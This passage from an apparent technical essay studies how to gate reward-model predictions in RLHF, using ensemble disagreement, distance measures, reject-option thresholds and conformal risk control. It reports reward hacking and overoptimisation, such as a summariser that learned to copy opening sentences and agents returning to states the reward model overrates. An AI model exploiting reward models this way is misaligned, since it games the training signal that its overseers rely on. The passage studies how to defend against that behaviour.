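The method clearly beat all three ensembles, but most of the gain came from the new reward model. The distance penalty added little for helpfulness but more for harmlessness. Miao and colleagues did not see the same separation between hacked and normal responses in standard reward models, so a designer cannot simply add this distance to an existing reward model.

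Their distance also measures how far a response is from the policy's earlier outputs, rather than from the responses people have judged. This makes it much like a KL penalty, except that it tracks changes in meaning rather than in the probabilities of individual words. A gate based on this distance would reject a response far from those earlier outputs even if the reward model was trained on many similar examples.

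A short distance from the training data does not guarantee that a prediction is right either. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a language model, each with a different strength of penalty for moving away from its starting point, then trained each version further on the mean of three reward models. With the strongest penalty, responses were slightly closer to the reward models' training data than with the weakest (a distance of 0.163 against 0.175), but disagreement was higher (2.09 against 1.80) and their measure of overoptimisation was almost five times as high.

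This is weak evidence. Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation between the penalty and overoptimisation, and call it significant at the 5% level. But the correlation rests on only three results, which can be ranked in six ways, so chance alone would produce a perfect increasing order one time in six. They also contradict their own measurements by blaming responses that moved away from the training data, when the responses they measured had moved closer to it.

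The summariser that learned to copy opening sentences gives a stronger reason to distrust a short distance from the training data. Copied summaries were common in that data and people had preferred them, so neither distance nor disagreement would have revealed the problem. A gate that required both to be low would catch more errors on unfamiliar inputs, but the designer would still need better labels to fix mistakes in the labels themselves.

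## Where to set the threshold and what rejection costs

Whether a gate measures disagreement, distance or both, someone has to set its threshold. A stricter one removes more wrong predictions, but also more right ones. Statisticians have studied this choice for decades as classification with a reject option. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe such a gate by its coverage and its risk. If a(x) is 1 when the gate accepts the prediction for input x and 0 when it rejects it,

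coverage = E[a(x)]

risk = E[a(x) · loss(x)] / E[a(x)]

Coverage is the share of predictions that the gate accepts. Risk is the average loss on those predictions, which equals their error rate if a wrong prediction has a loss of 1 and a right one a loss of 0. An error rate means little without the coverage, because a gate that accepts only one easy prediction in a thousand can have an error rate of zero.

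### When a prediction is worth accepting

Suppose a right prediction gains g, a wrong one loses l and an ignored one counts 0. If a prediction has probability p of being right, accepting it is worth pg − (1 − p)l on average. This is positive when

p > l/(g + l)

The rule comes from Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970, which assume that the designer knows the probabilities exactly. With g = 1 and l = 4, the gate should accept predictions that are more than 80% likely to be right. When g and l are equal, the threshold is 50%, as *TIAR* (2026) notes for language models that earn +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer.

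The right threshold depends on the value of ignoring a prediction, which is rarely exactly 0. If that value is v, the rule becomes p > (l + v)/(g + l). With g = 1 and l = 4, the threshold is 80% when v = 0. It drops to 60% if each ignored prediction loses 1 point by slowing the agent's learning (v = −1), and rises to 90% if a stronger judge can supply a substitute worth 0.5.

In the following example, the reward model is right 95% of the time on 700 of 1,000 states, 75% of the time on 200 and 40% of the time on the other 100. The values assume g = 1 and v = 0.

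| Groups accepted | Coverage | Wrong among accepted | Value if l = 4 | Value if l = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 100% | 14.5% | 275 | 710 |
| 95% and 75% | 90% | 9.4% | 475 | 730 |
| 95% only | 70% | 5.0% | 525 | 630 |

The strictest gate discards 190 correct predictions to avoid 110 wrong ones. That is worthwhile if an error does four times as much harm as a correct prediction does good, but not if they count equally. If l is the ratio of that harm to that good, the strictest gate is best when l is between 3 and 19, and the middle one when l is between about 0.67 and 3. The gate should accept everything when l is below about 0.67 and reject everything when l is above 19.

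A designer who cannot assign a weight to errors can fix a maximum error rate and maximize coverage, or fix a minimum coverage and minimize the error rate. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes both approaches. In the example, a maximum error rate of 10% selects the middle gate if each group must pass or fail as a whole. Setting l to 2 selects the same gate, so the designer has still weighted errors implicitly.

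In reinforcement learning, l varies because an agent returns to states that the reward model overrates, so a single wrong prediction can do harm hundreds of times. It also depends on the direction of the error. In FRESH, "bad" predictions add nothing, so a gate only has to block false "good" predictions.

### How many right predictions a gate discards

*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies the acceptance rule to language models working on mathematics problems. A small network repeatedly estimates the chance that the final answer will be right. When the estimate falls below the value of the fallback, the model stops writing.

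The small model Phi-3 answers 16% of the competition problems in OlympiadBench correctly. When a confidence score was used to reject 90% of its attempts, accuracy on the rest rose to 64%, compared with 34% for the baseline methods at the same coverage. But this also discarded 96 of the 160 correct answers Phi-3 would have given per 1,000 problems. For a second model, Qwen2.5, rejecting the same share raised accuracy from 43% to 91% but discarded 339 of its 430 correct answers per 1,000 problems.

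Discarding most of the correct answers is acceptable if a wrong answer has serious consequences or a person can take over, but it works poorly for an agent that needs frequent rewards to learn.

### Disagreement is not a probability

Accepting a prediction is worthwhile when its probability of being correct, p, exceeds l/(g + l), where g is the gain from accepting a correct prediction and l is the loss from accepting a wrong one. An ensemble provides only a measure of how much its members disagree, so p has to be estimated. The designer can collect fresh labels, group the predictions by disagreement and measure how often each group is right. The threshold is then the level of disagreement at which accuracy drops below l/(g + l).

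To estimate an accuracy of about 80% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the designer needs about 250 labels in that group alone. Narrowing the margin to 2.5 points requires about 980 labels, almost twice the 500 marks that trained FRESH's first feedback model for Bowling.

Some of the difficulty comes from how reward models are trained. Hahami and colleagues point out that Bradley-Terry training gives 51% and 99% preferences the same label, which harms calibration. They suggest recording annotators' confidence and training with the Brier score, the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome.

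*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule, which uses a single threshold, is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for separate classes. For example, when a feedback model assigns its prediction a probability of 85%, it might be right only 70% of the time for "good" but 85% of the time for "bad". A stricter threshold for "good" would correct part of the error.

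Another option is to predict the errors directly. In *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to predict, from recent data, which forecasts would have unusually large errors. The rank correlation between predicted and actual errors ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. Gleave and Irving found a correlation of at most 0.36 for disagreement among language reward models, although the tasks are too different for a fair comparison. The correlation fell when Inácio and colleagues applied their model to a new dataset, but retraining it on 30% of the new data recovered much of the loss. A policy in training keeps moving to new data, so a designer would have to retrain the error model repeatedly.

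### Small ensembles measure spread badly

Even a well-chosen threshold works poorly if the measured disagreement is noisy. For roughly normal predictions, the relative error of the variance is 71% with five ensemble members and still 47% with ten. The table gives the chance that a prediction passes the threshold even though the spread across a very large ensemble would exceed it.

| True spread | Passes with five members | Passes with ten members |
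|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times the threshold | 37% | 24% |
| Twice the threshold | 9% | 1% |

A state that passes the threshold by luck keeps passing until the networks retrain, because the same five networks return the same numbers at every visit. If its predicted reward is also too high, the agent has an incentive to return to it. Adding networks helps slowly, since halving the relative error of a five-member ensemble requires expanding it to 17 members.

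### Fixed thresholds and percentiles

FRESH uses fixed thresholds, which depend on the scale of the predictions. Their effect changes whenever the reward model is retrained or the agent starts visiting different states. Suppose the designer accepts only the 95% group in the example above. Training then changes the agent's behaviour, so that of every 1,000 states it visits, 300 belong to the 95% group, 200 to the 75% group and 500 to the 40% group. The threshold now accepts the predictions for 300 of these states and rejects the other 700.

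| | Coverage | Wrong among accepted | Value if l = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 70% | 5% | 525 |
| After, same threshold | 30% | 5% | 225 |
| After, threshold reset to keep 70% | 70% | 26% | −225 |

With a fixed threshold, the agent loses more than half of its guidance. A threshold that always accepts the most confident 70% of recent predictions prevents that loss, but it also accepts predictions for 200 states on which the reward model is usually wrong. A designer should therefore monitor coverage (the share of predictions accepted) during training and respond to a sharp fall by collecting labels rather than loosening the threshold.

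Many systems instead set the threshold at a percentile computed on the training data and then keep it fixed, much as MOReL does with a mean and standard deviation. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this in DOSER, an offline reinforcement learning method. DOSER adds noise to an action, uses a network to remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original. The network restores familiar actions more accurately, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar one.

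Setting the threshold at a percentile determines how many familiar inputs are rejected, but not how many unfamiliar ones are accepted. Wang and colleagues used the 99th percentile and tested the gate on 5,000 recorded actions and 5,000 copies with random noise added. It wrongly flagged 43 of the recorded actions. It missed 42% of the noisy copies at a noise scale of 0.5, 3% at a scale of 1 and none at 5. Small departures from the data are the hardest to catch, and a policy that changes gradually makes many of them.

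The right percentile also varies by task, and Wang and colleagues used settings from the 60th to the 99th. Narrow datasets generally needed a stricter threshold to catch unfamiliar actions, while diverse ones needed a more lenient threshold to let familiar actions pass. On three datasets, the share of familiar actions rose steadily during training, so coverage can rise as well as fall.

### Conformal thresholds and what they assume

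Conformal methods choose a threshold from labelled examples in a way that guarantees a limit on errors, whatever the model. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) applies one to a language model that judges which of two responses is better. The loss is 1 if the judge commits to a verdict that people disagree with. It is 0 if the verdict is right or the judge abstains. The method picks the loosest threshold for which

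(accepted errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of labelled examples and α is the limit. The added 1 in the numerator assumes that the next verdict will be wrong. With 999 examples and a limit of 5%, the gate may accept 49 wrong verdicts.

This limits accepted errors as a share of all cases, including rejected ones. In the 1,000-state example, a gate could accept the whole 95% group and 56 states from the 75% group. It would then accept 49 errors in 756 predictions, an error rate of 6.5%, and still meet the 5% limit because 49 is 4.9% of 1,000.

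*SCOPE* (2026) instead limits the error rate among accepted verdicts, which is usually what the designer of a gate wants. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) does the same using an exact confidence limit for a proportion. A designer who chooses the threshold in advance needs at least 59 accepted examples with no errors, or 93 with one error, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of accepted verdicts are wrong.

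These methods can work well on a fixed set of questions. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) guaranteed over 80% agreement with people at almost 80% coverage, on comparisons where GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement. Its system uses cheaper models first and passes uncertain cases to stronger ones. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* also found that sending uncertain cases to a second mode of evaluation gives more coverage than rejecting them.

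The basic conformal guarantee requires that the loss never rise as the gate becomes stricter, and that the labelled examples be exchangeable with future cases, meaning that any order of old and new cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable, but cases generated by a policy in training are not, because the policy changes.

For example, suppose 95% of the untrained policy's accepted outputs are familiar to the reward model, which is wrong on 5% of them. The other 5% are unfamiliar, and it is wrong on 60% of those. The overall error rate is 7.75%. If training makes half of all accepted outputs unfamiliar, the error rate rises to 32.5%, although neither the reward model nor the gate has changed. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) makes the same point about robot controllers, where a threshold calibrated under one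 policy holds only for that policy, and the next policy needs an extra margin that depends on how much the behaviour may have changed.

### Repairing the guarantee

The designer usually knows how a policy has changed, even if the errors in its new behaviour are unknown. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this knowledge to weight each old example by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. In the example above, each unfamiliar output gets a weight of 10. If the designer has 200 labels, only about ten are for unfamiliar outputs, and those ten largely determine the estimate.

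Prinster and colleagues therefore limit the ratio. If the new policy may be at most twice as likely as the old one to produce any output, the unfamiliar share cannot exceed 10% and the error rate cannot exceed 10.5%. Their method begins with a safe policy and finds how far the limit can be relaxed before the estimated risk exceeds the user's tolerance. It then enforces the limit by sampling from the new policy and discarding some outputs.

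If designers estimate the risk of many candidates and deploy the most ambitious one that looks safe, they are more likely to pick one whose risk they underestimated. The same bias arises in ordinary tuning, when they try twenty thresholds on one set of labels and keep the loosest that passes.

Prinster and colleagues' guarantee covers the average risk over possible sets of labels, so a particular set can still lead to an unsafe choice. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) instead aim to keep the risk below the limit with high probability in every round. They estimate the largest amount by which the method may understate any candidate's risk and add it to every risk estimate. This guarantee holds only as the number of rounds approaches infinity, and it assumes that the policy does not influence which situations come next.

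That assumption is reasonable for a language model that answers separate prompts, but not for a game in which each action affects the next state. Ratios also multiply across steps, so a new policy that makes each of 100 actions 1.1 times as likely makes the whole sequence about 14,000 times as likely. We can then learn almost nothing about the new policy from the old policy's labels. In long tasks, the practical remedy is to recalibrate often with labels from the current policy.

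### The cost in data

A strict confidence threshold can leave the agent with the sparse-reward problem that human feedback was meant to ease. Suppose an agent must make ten good moves in a row before the game rewards it, and each prediction is accepted or rejected independently. If the threshold accepts 97% of predictions, the agent receives guidance on all ten moves in 74% of attempts. This falls to 20% if the threshold accepts 85% of predictions, and to 3% if it accepts 70%. In practice, rejections cluster, so the agent may get full guidance on familiar stretches and none on the unfamiliar ones where it needs help most.

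Training can also push coverage much lower than the acceptance rule suggests. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a language model learned to answer mathematics problems or reply that it did not know. Its initial accuracy was 70.1%, so with g = 1 an average answer broke even at a penalty l of about 2.3. At 1.25 times the break-even penalty, the model declined only 11% of the harder problems, which it had solved in at most five of eight attempts, and 1% of the rest. At four times the break-even penalty, an average answer lost about 2.1 points. The acceptance rule would then require about 90% accuracy, so the model should still have answered the easiest problems. But in both training runs it stopped answering at least 99% of problems, including those it had previously solved in all eight attempts. An agent may react to a strict gate in the same way if it learns that a whole kind of behaviour earns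 little reward on average.

More labels can restore coverage, and El-Yaniv and Wiener calculate how fast coverage grows with the number of labels in an ideal case. Their gate, like the ideal ensemble that may answer "I don't know", accepts a prediction only when all hypotheses that fit the labels agree on it. If the labels are free of noise and one of the hypotheses is true, the gate never accepts a wrong prediction, and no other gate with that property has higher coverage.

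Suppose states lie between 0 and 1, and all those above an unknown cut-off are good. If the highest known bad state is 0.3 and the lowest known good one is 0.7, the gate rejects everything in between. With 99 labeled states chosen uniformly at random, this gap averages about 2% of the range, and halving it to about 1% takes about twice as many labels (199).

With richer hypotheses, extra labels may not help. Suppose the states lie on a circle, all of them are good, and the hypotheses are straight lines that separate good states from bad. Some line can always cut off any single unlabelled point, so the gate rejects every unlabelled state, however many labels it has. An ensemble of five networks avoids this only because it contains five hypotheses instead of all those that fit the labels, so it also loses the guarantee.

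New labels have to cover the rejected states, but an agent that avoids those states won't collect the data to be labeled. *LEASE* (2024) reduces the need for human labels by training a reward model partly on labels that the model generates itself. It keeps a generated label only if the predicted preference is confident and the uncertainty is low. But if all members of the ensemble confidently make the same error, the wrong label passes both tests and becomes training data.

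### The cost in computation

Ten full copies of a reward model take ten times the memory and computation of one copy for every prediction. Ten heads on a shared model add very little of either. Banerjee and colleagues attached ten heads, each with 2,048 weights, to a language model with 2 billion parameters. The whole ensemble takes up 9.34 gigabytes on disk, whereas ten separate copies would take up about 93.

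This saving reduces the variety among ensemble members. Pretraining each member separately provides more variety but multiplies the most compute-intensive stage of training. Hahami and colleagues point to a formula that estimates uncertainty from the last layer of a single network and requires less computation. With 2,048 features, it takes about 4 million multiplications per response, while the language model needs about 2 billion for each token. The formula also avoids the sampling noise of a small ensemble.

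### Experiments that vary the threshold

Few recent experiments vary a threshold on reward predictions, and the closest ones use other confidence scores. *RLBFF* (2025) filters reward model training data by how closely the principles behind the feedback match. Similarity thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 left 95,000, 33,000 and 11,000 examples, and 0.8 produced the best reward model. *GD²PO* (2026) trains a language model on several rewards at once and filters out responses where the rewards conflict. Every threshold tested beat training without the filter, and an intermediate value of 0.5 did best. Stricter thresholds removed more responses early in training.

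FRESH also did best with a gate that rejected a small share of predictions. The agreement between studies is encouraging but weak, because each tried only a few thresholds. With three thresholds, the middle one would perform best a third of the time by chance.

The most direct test of an ensemble gate in 2026 found no noticeable benefit. DOSER uses a learned model of the environment to decide which unfamiliar actions to penalise. An action gets a bonus if its predicted next state is familiar and at least as valuable as the one that the best familiar action leads to, and a penalty otherwise. Wang and colleagues trained five such models and treated an action as harmful if the variance of their predictions exceeded the 99th percentile on the training data. This gate filtered out fewer than 5% of actions and did not noticeably improve performance in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task.

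Wang and colleagues suggest that their model already predicted moderately unfamiliar outcomes well, or that their five-member ensemble was too small. The second explanation is plausible, because the ensemble often classified unfamiliar actions as familiar in a simple navigation test. The gate may also have been redundant, because DOSER already penalises actions that lead to unfamiliar states. The gate could therefore change the outcome only when the predicted state looked familiar and valuable but the models disagreed.

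The test was also mild, because Wang and colleagues report the gate's results only with fully trained environment models, which leave it fewer errors to catch. In a separate experiment, they stopped training the model after 10,000 or 20,000 steps instead of 100,000, and the agents did worse. On one dataset, these agents could do worse than agents that used no environment model.
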